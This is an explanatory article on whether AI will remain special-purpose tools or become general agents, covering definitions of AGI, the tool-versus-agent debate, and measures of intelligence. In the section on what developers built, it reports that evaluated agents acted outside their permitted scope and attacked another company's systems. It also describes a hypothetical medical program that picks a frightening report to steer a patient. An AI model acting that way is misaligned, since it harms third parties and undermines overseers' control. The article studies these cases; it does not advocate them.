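# Will AI remain a set of special-purpose tools? The dispute over generality, understanding and culture in machines

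## Four questions inside one dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things people use their minds for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing a patient. For most of its history the field produced narrow AI, systems built or trained for one kind of task. Its best-known products today are large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A single model can draft a contract, find a fault in a computer program and explain a proof. Some researchers expect AI to remain a set of tools that help people with particular jobs, while others think that broadly capable machines are coming or have already arrived. Researchers on both sides also disagree among themselves about whether a broadly capable machine would still lack the understanding, the body and the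 culture behind human intelligence.

Much of the argument uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a machine that can do, or learn to do, many different kinds of task. The usual standard of comparison is a human being, but definitions otherwise differ. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort them by whether the machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether "the tasks" means everything, everything humans can do, or just the important part of either. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that AGI was once the rallying term of a few researchers who held on to the idea of thinking machines through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field was struggling. He reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said AGI might have arrived, or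 be about to arrive, with its new model Astra. By some older definitions, it arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, observes in the same article that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious.

People who argue about AGI are therefore often arguing about different things. It helps to ask separately how many kinds of task a system can do, how far it acts without direction, whether it understands what it is dealing with, and whether it takes part in a culture. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, and four everyday examples show why.

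### Where the questions come apart

A chess program on an ordinary computer will beat the best human player, but it cannot play draughts or explain what chess is. A system can also have breadth without much skill. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Skill and breadth therefore need different measurements, though much discussion of AGI confuses the two.

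A machine can work independently without being general. Once somebody sets a thermostat, it measures the room and switches the heating on and off unsupervised, but that is its only task. We can also imagine a system that answers any question correctly but does nothing until asked. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, compare current language models to the Oracle of Delphi because they respond only when asked, and hold that a system need not set its own goals to count as intelligent. Will Conner, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), found this argument too quick. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form and pursue new goals when its situation changes, which would make some independence part of generality.

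The two ends of this scale are usually called tool and agent. A tool does a task under the direction of a person, who chooses the goals and actions. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little direction along the way. The thermostat is an agent only in a minimal sense, since a person sets its goal. Economists also distinguish augmentation, which helps a person do a task, from automation, which does the task in the person's place. Whether a system is a tool or an agent does not determine whether it augments or automates. A dishwasher is a tool that automates a task, while an agent that gathers documents overnight for a lawyer may help her do her job better without replacing her.

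Understanding is harder to define. A professional translator who knows both languages and has a dictionary of technical terms can turn a German paper on turbine blades into good English without knowing how a turbine works. An engineer may find nothing to correct. But if the engineer asks her which of two blade designs would crack first, and the paper doesn't say, she can't answer. Correct output in one task therefore doesn't show that she understands the subject. She still understands some of it, because she knows what metal and cracking are and what each sentence means. Understanding comes in degrees, and it can vary from one topic to another.

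Three technical terms recur in this part of the dispute. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict what an action would do. The translator lacks one for turbines. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, such as the word "blade" and actual blades. Embodiment means having a body through which one senses and acts, and it is also the name of the view that thought depends on having one. When Goldfeder and colleagues mention understanding, they tie it to subjective experience, which is a much stronger requirement than being able to say which blade would crack.

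The last question is about culture, which is the knowledge, skills and norms that members of a group learn from one another. A hypothetical hermit teaches herself mathematics from a few old textbooks, proves new theorems and burns her notebooks. She is able and independent, and she understands her work, but she has learned from her culture without adding anything to it. A machine might also take from a culture without contributing, or contribute without taking. Researchers call culture cumulative when each generation improves on what it learned, until no individual could have invented the result alone. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or a library, is a means of storing and passing on what people know. Unlike the hermit, a library understands nothing, though it holds far more of a culture than any person does.

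### A short history of narrow and general AI

The ambition to build a general machine is older than the term AGI. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver. A user described a starting point, a goal and the permitted moves. The program compared the present state with the goal and looked for a move that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that move, the program made removing the obstacle a smaller goal and applied the same method to it. In principle this would work on any problem written in the required form, but in practice the program managed only logic exercises and small puzzles. More complex problems had too many possible sequences of moves for the computer to search, and the program had no knowledge of any subject to narrow them down.

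Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, instead gave up breadth for skill in a narrow field. Their builders questioned specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, from Stanford University, used several hundred such rules to suggest which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotic to give, but it could not advise on other medical problems, such as a broken leg.

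Researchers then tested their methods on games. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the design of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, back to a paper by Alan Turing from the early 1950s. In this design, the program searches ahead through possible moves and scores each resulting position. The method worked badly for the board game Go, where progress came from Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples lines of play at random and deliberately leaves some moves out. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, making actions that score well more likely. In 2013 researchers used it to train a simple neural network to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. DeepMind combined tree search and reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, which beat the top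 professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Experts had thought play at that level was at least ten years away.

Plaat presents this as a move from narrow intelligence towards a "somewhat more general" kind. That description fits the methods better than the systems they produce. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm, but each game required a separate training run and produced a separate network, and the network for Go could not play chess.

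With language models, the trained network itself became general. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer quiz questions and do simple sums with a single set of weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, without being trained separately for each task. A user described the task in ordinary words or gave a few examples, and the network attempted it, often badly. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas attributes this generality to what the network was trained to do. Predicting the next word is one specific task, like winning at chess, he argues, but a system cannot do it well without picking up grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world.

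### How developers build a language model and turn it into an agent

Training starts with an enormous quantity of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network one stretch at a time. For each stretch, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. After "she put the kettle on the", a half-trained network might give "stove" a probability of 0.2. The training program then computes an error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the error is about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. The program slightly adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions, to reduce the error, then moves on to the next stretch. To write new text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds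 it to the end and runs the network again.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of this stage as an imperfect but surprisingly rich statistical summary of a huge body of human writing. Developers make models of images, sound and video in a similar way. However, a network trained only to predict text is awkward to use. If it is given a question, it may well add five more, because pages of questions are common on the web.

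Instruction training deals with that. Developers collect examples of requests with good responses and train the network on them using the same prediction method. Then people rate the model's responses, and reinforcement learning makes the kind they prefer more likely. Farrell and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people do this rating, and count their work, along with the original authors' writing, among the human contributions the model depends on.

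Reinforcement learning can also work without the raters when a program can check the result. Developers give the model a mathematical problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests the code must pass. The model writes many attempts, each with a long run of intermediate steps. A checker scores the outcomes, and training makes the steps that led to correct ones more likely. This complicates any claim that a model merely repeats its sources, because the model is learning from text it generated itself, based on which attempts succeeded. Human writing still supplied the starting point, however, and people choose what to reward.

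Even after all this training, a model only takes in text or images and puts out more of the same. Developers therefore wrap it in a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Suppose a user asks for a repair to a faulty program. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available commands. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file, and the harness carries it out, adds the file's contents to the text, and calls the model again. The loop runs until the model outputs a message that the work is finished or it reaches a preset limit. Saved notes serve as memory, since the weights normally stay fixed during use. Whether a language model is a tool or an agent depends partly on the harness, because the same model can wait for questions in a chat window or work through a long job alone.

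### Four positions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 guide to their view in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. "General-purpose" here describes the range of uses, and electricity has many uses without being intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that any intelligence is general, whereas Chen and colleagues hold that current language models already have general intelligence. These last two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Chen's conclusion, as Johnson quotes it in a piece for the University of California, is that current models have general intelligence so far as individual humans do. Someone who denies that humans have it can accept that conclusion. Farrell and colleagues regard large models as a new cultural technology and think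 it is a mistake to see them as agents.

In the table, a dash marks a question on which a position's main argument does not depend.

| Position | Breadth of tasks | Independence of action | Understanding | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool (AI as Normal Technology) | A general-purpose technology | People can and should stay in control | – | AI joins the tools to which humans owe their abilities |
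| No intelligence is general (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Even humans are specialised; fast learning of useful tasks is the better aim | – | Outside their scope, for want of a test | – |
| Machines are already general (Chen and colleagues) | Current models are general if individual humans are | Intelligence does not require it | Behaviour is the evidence, as it is with people | – |
| Large models are a cultural technology (Farrell and colleagues) | Many kinds of operation on recorded human culture | Models are not agents, and more scale will not make them so | Models have no conception of true and false | Models pass on and reorganise what people have made |

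## The view that AI will remain a tool under human direction

The best-known recent case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. They argue that today's AI is a technology like others, and that picturing it as a separate species or a humanlike mind is misleading. They predict that this will stay true for the foreseeable future. They also argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

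Someone who expects AI to escape human control may still agree entirely that it shouldn't. In their later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the two call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they think the choices of people and institutions could still produce very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

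When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they are making a claim about who directs it and how fast it changes society. They don't say that AI will stay narrow, and a system that could do thousands of kinds of task would be compatible with their thesis. As Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they class AI with general-purpose technologies such as the car and the internet. They expect profound effects, some of them unforeseeable, and note that chatbot companions took most observers by surprise.

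### From invention to adoption

Much of the argument depends on separating three processes. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into products. In diffusion, or adoption, people and organisations take up those products and change how they work. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. His example begins with language models, which companies use to make code editors. Individuals then use the editors to create simple apps, and software may eventually become extremely personalised.

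Different obstacles slow each stage. In the Mozilla Foundation's *In 2025 AI adoption will continue to lag innovation*, Kapoor gives the example of software that transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient. The capability has existed for a long time, but the software sometimes invents things nobody said, and fixing that for a clinic takes people who know clinics. Other obstacles have nothing to do with the software. The AI as Normal Technology guide mentions air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Similarly, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

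Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in invention separately, as a ladder of generality. Each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. The bottom rung is special-purpose hardware, which requires a new machine for each new task. A programmable computer can be reconfigured for a new task. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory like any other data, so changing the task means loading different software.

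On those rungs a person still has to work out how to do the task. Machine learning removes much of that work, because the programmer collects examples and an algorithm finds the rule. In older machine learning, specialists also had to decide which features of the examples mattered, such as the number of exclamation marks in an email that might be spam. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, finds useful features in the raw data. The next rung is the pretrained model, which its developers have already trained on a large general collection of data, so a new task needs far fewer examples. The rung after that is the instruction-tuned model. Its user may need no examples and can describe the task in a sentence.

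The ladder traces how computers have become more general. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how many rungs remain, and they warn against judging the remaining distance from the current rung. For example, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, had programmable computers and hoped for major progress in a single summer.

As AI has become more general, developing applications for some tasks, such as translation, has come to take very little effort. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI won't work as delivered for consequential tasks where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play millions of games against itself without hurting anyone. A self-driving car also improves through experience, but its developers must get much of that experience on real roads and can only extend its range as fast as safety allows. Second Thoughts'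 *Lab vs. Life* extends this concern to the whole field with the question "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" If it can't, invention has to wait for adoption, because the systems would need experience that only real workplaces provide.

### What slow adoption does and doesn't show

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, oliviahelens finds significant flaws in it and says it is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. One possible objection is that slow adoption is weak evidence about what AI can do. If a hospital takes ten years to change its procedures, we learn much more about hospitals than about the software it chose not to buy.

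Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the AI as Normal Technology guide. They expect slow change because effects will arrive gradually even if capabilities advance quickly, "not because capabilities will hit a wall". Some readers warmed to their thesis after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either. The objection therefore doesn't apply to their thesis, though it does apply to anyone who cites the thesis as a reason to think machines will remain limited in what they can do.

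Whether adoption is slow is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use a system and for what. They report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users ran one on a given day. They concede that AI adoption feels faster than that of earlier technologies, and no longer attribute this mainly to bias. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and they have to decide whether to use it.

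The historical record gives them only partial support. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits a trend to technologies that eventually reached 70% of American households, and finds that the time they took to do so fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. That trend leaves out technologies that never caught on, and a household can buy a refrigerator more easily than a firm can reorganise. Still, if past technologies are a guide, the "decades" in the essay should be fewer than electricity needed.

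### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide "intelligence" into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its environment. A chess program plays chess extremely well but has no power over anything else, while a mediocre program that can move a company's money has a good deal of power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say this distinction rebuts the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

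Capability could still bring power if a system became so good at predicting or manipulating people that nobody could restrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chess is unusual because computation alone gives a machine a decisive advantage, whereas good forecasting teams already come close to the limit set by chance and missing data.

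Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he has compared AI with the wrong thing, because human ability owes more to tools, including AI, than to biology. But the more AI the human team may use, the less we learn about AI from the comparison, so the prediction remains a real test only while the team's software stays simple. The prediction about persuasion is also worded narrowly, and it could still hold even if a system beat the best human persuaders at changing opinions or raising donations.

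On this view, control comes mostly from outside the system. A bank limits what each clerk may sign and audits the books, rather than relying on good character alone. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar measures for AI, such as monitoring and restricted access. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they say that control without alignment (without first giving the system the right goals) is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They argue that this would not produce superintelligence, because a better design doesn't remove a regulator or a shortage of real-world data. In a footnote they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

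The word "control" leaves unclear how much direction people would keep. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to hand most of their big decisions to AI advisers. The post argues that systems capable of this would be close to AGI, whatever they are called. An AI adviser is a tool as long as the executive weighs its advice and chooses what to do. An executive who approves whatever it recommends keeps the legal authority but has given up that choice, so the system is no longer a tool.

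### Covering every task with bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way that AI could become able to do everything without any single system doing it all. He described AI as a collection of services, each a system that performs a bounded task with limited time and resources and delivers a result. Suppose city officials want a bridge. One service proposes designs, another calculates the loads, and others estimate costs or look for conflicts with the building code. The officials then choose among the results. None of the services needs a plan for the city or a goal that outlasts its task.

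A fixed list of services would always have gaps, but Drexler treats AI development as work that services can also do. They can collect data, choose a design, and train and test a new system. When somebody brings a task that no existing service covers, the development services build one that does. The collection as a whole can therefore extend to any task, although no component is general. AI can also speed up its own progress this way without any one system rewriting itself.

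The proposal shows that covering a wide range of tasks doesn't logically require a general agent. Someone could still build one, and Drexler doesn't claim otherwise. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying he assumes that concerns about agents are important. The post also argues that people who had safe systems made of tools could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents.

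Language models only partly fit Drexler's picture. A single network now does work that he would have spread over many services. But each call to that network is still a bounded task, and a harness has to join the calls together for the system to act as an agent.

### Tool AI and the pressure to let it act

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had drawn a similar distinction between calculating and acting. He based his proposal for "tool AI" on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver may take it or ask for another. In a passage that Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky described two steps. First, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. Then the tool summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky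 thought that programmers could nearly always separate these steps, and could therefore run even an AGI as a tool. In his view, such a system would be extremely useful and would have no reason to deceive anyone, because nothing in it would maximise the effect of its report.

That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Commenters in the thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* discuss a medical program that picks its report by predicting what will happen once the patient reads it. The program could "cure" a disease with a report so frightening that the patient dies. One commenter replies that such a program is still an agent in spirit, because a true tool would work out the answer separately from the best way to present it. The reply is fair, but it means a system that only prints text is not automatically a tool. *Tools want to become agents* raises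 a different difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person owns, and the most capable thing they own may be the AI. The tool could then correctly recommend running it as an agent.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, accepts that tool AI is possible but argues that it will lose the competition with agents. His economic argument is that as a machine improves, its owner gains more by removing the human from the process. The argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process. If a person's checking takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose a program takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes five more to approve it. Then *h* is one half, so improving the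 program can at most double the speed. Removing the person would also double it. But if the program were ten times faster, the whole process would take five and a half minutes, and removing the person would cut that to half a minute, making it eleven times faster.

The human check may also lose its value. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing well among the suggestions of several programs. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square, and people now mainly prepare openings. Someone who only approves a machine's choices also gets out of practice, like a driver who follows satellite navigation and can no longer find the way without it.

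Gwern also argues that agents have an advantage in intelligence. He reasons that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always refrain from acting. With enough experience to learn when to refrain, it should do at least as well as the tool, and it will often do better because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system must find the temperature at which a part fails, to within 1% of the possible range. It needs on the order of 100 tests at random temperatures, but only seven if it picks each test to halve the remaining range. In general, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. His larger example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting recorded human moves and went beyond it by playing against itself.

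Gwern's arguments about intelligence and economics support different conclusions. The first shows that good tools will contain a lot of agent-like searching. A program that chooses its next test is taking actions in Gwern's sense, but it can still hand its finding to an engineer who decides what to build. Only the economic argument gives people a reason to give up the final decision, and its force varies by field. If designing a drug takes a month and testing it in patients takes six years, removing the person who approves the trial saves almost no time. Narayanan and Kapoor reason the same way when they say that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are seldom the bottleneck. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, though he thinks the economic pressure to adopt them will persist.

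### What developers went on to build

Gwern has been largely right on the economic point. The first version of ChatGPT worked in something close to Karnofsky's tool mode, writing an answer for a person to use or ignore. Developers now also train models to work through long tasks, and sell them as agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edit and run programs over many steps. *Aren't AIs just tools*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes this to users wanting agents, which makes building them good business. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book on the dangers of AI the site accompanies, add that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not developers want it.

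Karnofsky's separation is still available as a setting in coding agents. The harness can stop before each command and ask the user to approve it. But a long job may involve hundreds of commands, and a user who reads them all loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The record on intelligence is more mixed. Gwern wrote that a tool can't improve itself through its own efforts and merely gives its best guess from a fixed set of data. Yet language models got much of their breadth from a fixed set of data, before any reinforcement learning. Gwern himself says he regarded the worry that a tool might contain an agent as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only to predict text. Training on prediction made the tool more capable than he had expected, and also more like an agent.

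Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can keep control of AI. Agents are compatible with this view, since a person can control something that acts alone for an hour. Failures of control are much more direct evidence against it. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was evaluating in July had acted outside their permitted scope and attacked another company's systems. One such case doesn't show that control is impossible, and the obvious remedies, tighter limits on access and closer monitoring, are the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But it makes their claim that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" difficult to defend. It is also hard to reconcile with a central claim of their guide, that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", because these agents did their damage during a test.

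They could reply that giving an agent a way to act on the outside world already counts as deployment, whatever its developer calls it. That would save the principle but weaken the policy they draw from it. They tell policymakers to worry less about the speed of development and concentrate on deployment, where hospitals, courts and regulators have many chances to step in. If deployment begins inside the laboratory, the developer may be the only one able to step in.

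## The view that no intelligence is general

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI will become very general, but Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general". They hold that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence, and that researchers who pursue generality are pursuing something that can't exist. They would rather see systems that learn new tasks quickly and come to outperform people at the ones that matter.

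Their argument begins with natural selection, which shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world. As a result, people walk and handle objects without effort but struggle with chess, which is easy for a computer (a contrast known as Moravec's paradox). People then mistake the range of things they can do for the full range of possible tasks. At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun said we think we're general because "we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", according to the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

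Goldfeder and colleagues reply to two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an average educated adult can plan, move about, reason and do much else. They answer that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that a person can train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. They take this reason more seriously, because they value adaptation too, and they answer it with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that beat him easily are no longer hard to write.

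But Carlsen's defeats show a limit on human skill, not breadth. Someone who plays chess worse than a computer still plays it, and may also drive a car and keep accounts. Natural selection can't have favoured any of these abilities directly. The other example, echolocation, fits the claim better, since most people can't do it at all. Even so, some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though far less precisely than a bat.

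### General or universal

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", a remark covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means success across every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system's design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and large AI models both approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. In response to the chess example, he said he was impressed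 that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

LeCun and his co-authors answer that real brains have limited time and memory. They doubt that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but argue that even if it were, it could represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions (rules that give an output for each input).

A counting argument supports this view. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures made of 100 squares that are each black or white. A rule that sorts these pictures into "yes" and "no" can treat each one separately, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of about 10³⁰. A memory of 10¹⁵ bits has only 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, and it can't store more rules than it has states. A brain with that much memory would therefore be unable to store almost any of the possible rules, however it organised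 its memory.

However, nearly all of those rules follow no pattern, and the only way to state one is to list the answer for every picture. Learning one would mean memorising 10³⁰ arbitrary answers, and it is strange to call an inability to do that a blind spot. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post replying to LeCun, similarly argues that he reaches his conclusion only by counting all possible problems in all possible universes, when generality should mean the capacity to become competent in new fields through learning and abstraction.

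Hassabis's standard has the opposite problem, because it is too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, given enough time and memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. The limits that LeCun insists on separate good learners from bad ones. It makes more sense to ask how wide a range of real problems a system can learn to solve with the time, memory and data it actually has.

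### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, from a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready. The theorem is that no single method of learning or optimisation works best on every problem. The version for learning is simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose there are four inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each has a label, 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of the first three inputs and must predict the label of 11. Two complete labellings fit what it has seen, one for each possible label of 11.

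| Input | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 (not seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible labelling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever label the learner guesses, it is right for one of the two remaining labellings and wrong for the other. The same is true whatever the three known labels are, so the 16 possible labellings form eight such pairs, and any learner is right for exactly one labelling in each pair. Averaged over all 16, every learner is therefore right half the time, the same as guessing by coin toss.

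Now suppose the label depends only on the first bit. The input 10 has the label 1, so 11 must have it too. Any three examples determine the label of the fourth, because one of them shares its first bit. The learner succeeds because its assumption happens to be true of the problem. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point themselves when they say that a method wins by fitting its target.

They then use the theorem to argue that breadth isn't worthwhile, but the example doesn't support that. Only four of the 16 labellings depend only on the first bit, counting the two that give every input the same label. If the learner instead assumes that the label depends on at most one bit, without knowing which, six labellings fit, and three examples still settle the fourth input every time. The learner is now broader and does just as well on the original four. It will be wrong about some other labellings,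 such as the one in which only 11 has the label 1, but that doesn't matter if those never come up.

So the theorem determines a learner's average performance over all possible problems, but not how many of the problems that actually occur a single learner can handle. It also applies to specialists. If every labelling were equally likely, past examples would give no information about new ones, and a method designed for proteins would do no better than one designed for everything. Our world is far more orderly. The same chemistry operates in an engine and in a cell, and the same arithmetic works in a shop and in a laboratory. A learner that exploits such regularities can be broad without being universal, and Hassabis had already conceded that no practical system is universal.

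Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This is true if the system must spend energy on each task separately, but a child learns to count once and uses that skill for the rest of her life. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. It can also hurt performance when the tasks compete for room in the network or pull its weights in opposite directions, which researchers call negative transfer. Only tests of general models against specialists can show which effect is larger in practice.

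### Measuring performance, or measuring learning

The phrase "universal intelligence" comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and arbitrary machines. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it only places a person within a population. In words, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, this becomes

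Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ is the sum over all computable environments. At each step the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers do, because a tester can't assume that the subject understands instructions. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. The environment's weight in the sum is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

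Simple environments carry far more weight than complex ones. An agent gains more from a score of 0.9 in one environment with a 10-bit program than from perfect scores in 900 environments with 20-bit programs. Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible because, they argue, no system with finite resources could be strong on such a vast set of tasks. But an agent can score highly while failing in most environments, provided it does well in the simple ones. The preference for simplicity has the same effect as the assumption that only the first bit matters.

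Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal. Simplicity is also a poor guide to importance, since curing a disease may be worth more to us than winning a thousand simple games. Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a computer can only approximate the measure more and more closely, which makes it harder to base a practical test on it.

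François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that it is a mistake to measure performance alone, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a broader ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have learned it with a mind that could have learned other things. We cannot infer the same of a chess program, because much of the intelligence involved was that of the programmers.

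He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For one task, one course of training and a set level of skill, the core of his formula is

GD / (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. P is priors, the share the system had at the start. E is experience, the relevant information it took in while learning. Chollet measures all three by program length, relative to the shortest program that solves the task. He then averages over possible courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each task by how much we value it.

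Suppose three systems reach the same skill on a task where GD is 0.6. The first two start with P at 0.1, but one needs experience (E) of 0.2 and scores 2, while the other needs 0.5 and scores 1. The third system's developers built in nearly everything, so its P is 0.9 and its E is 0.1, and it scores only 0.6.

Chollet says that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. There is no contradiction if generality comes in degrees, which is how *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reads Chollet's definition. Chollet built a test on that definition, a set of visual puzzles called ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle.

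### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal close to Chollet's, but they don't want humans as the yardstick. They call it Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly the system learns new skills. This measure avoids an endless checklist of abilities and doesn't require the system to be good at everything at once.

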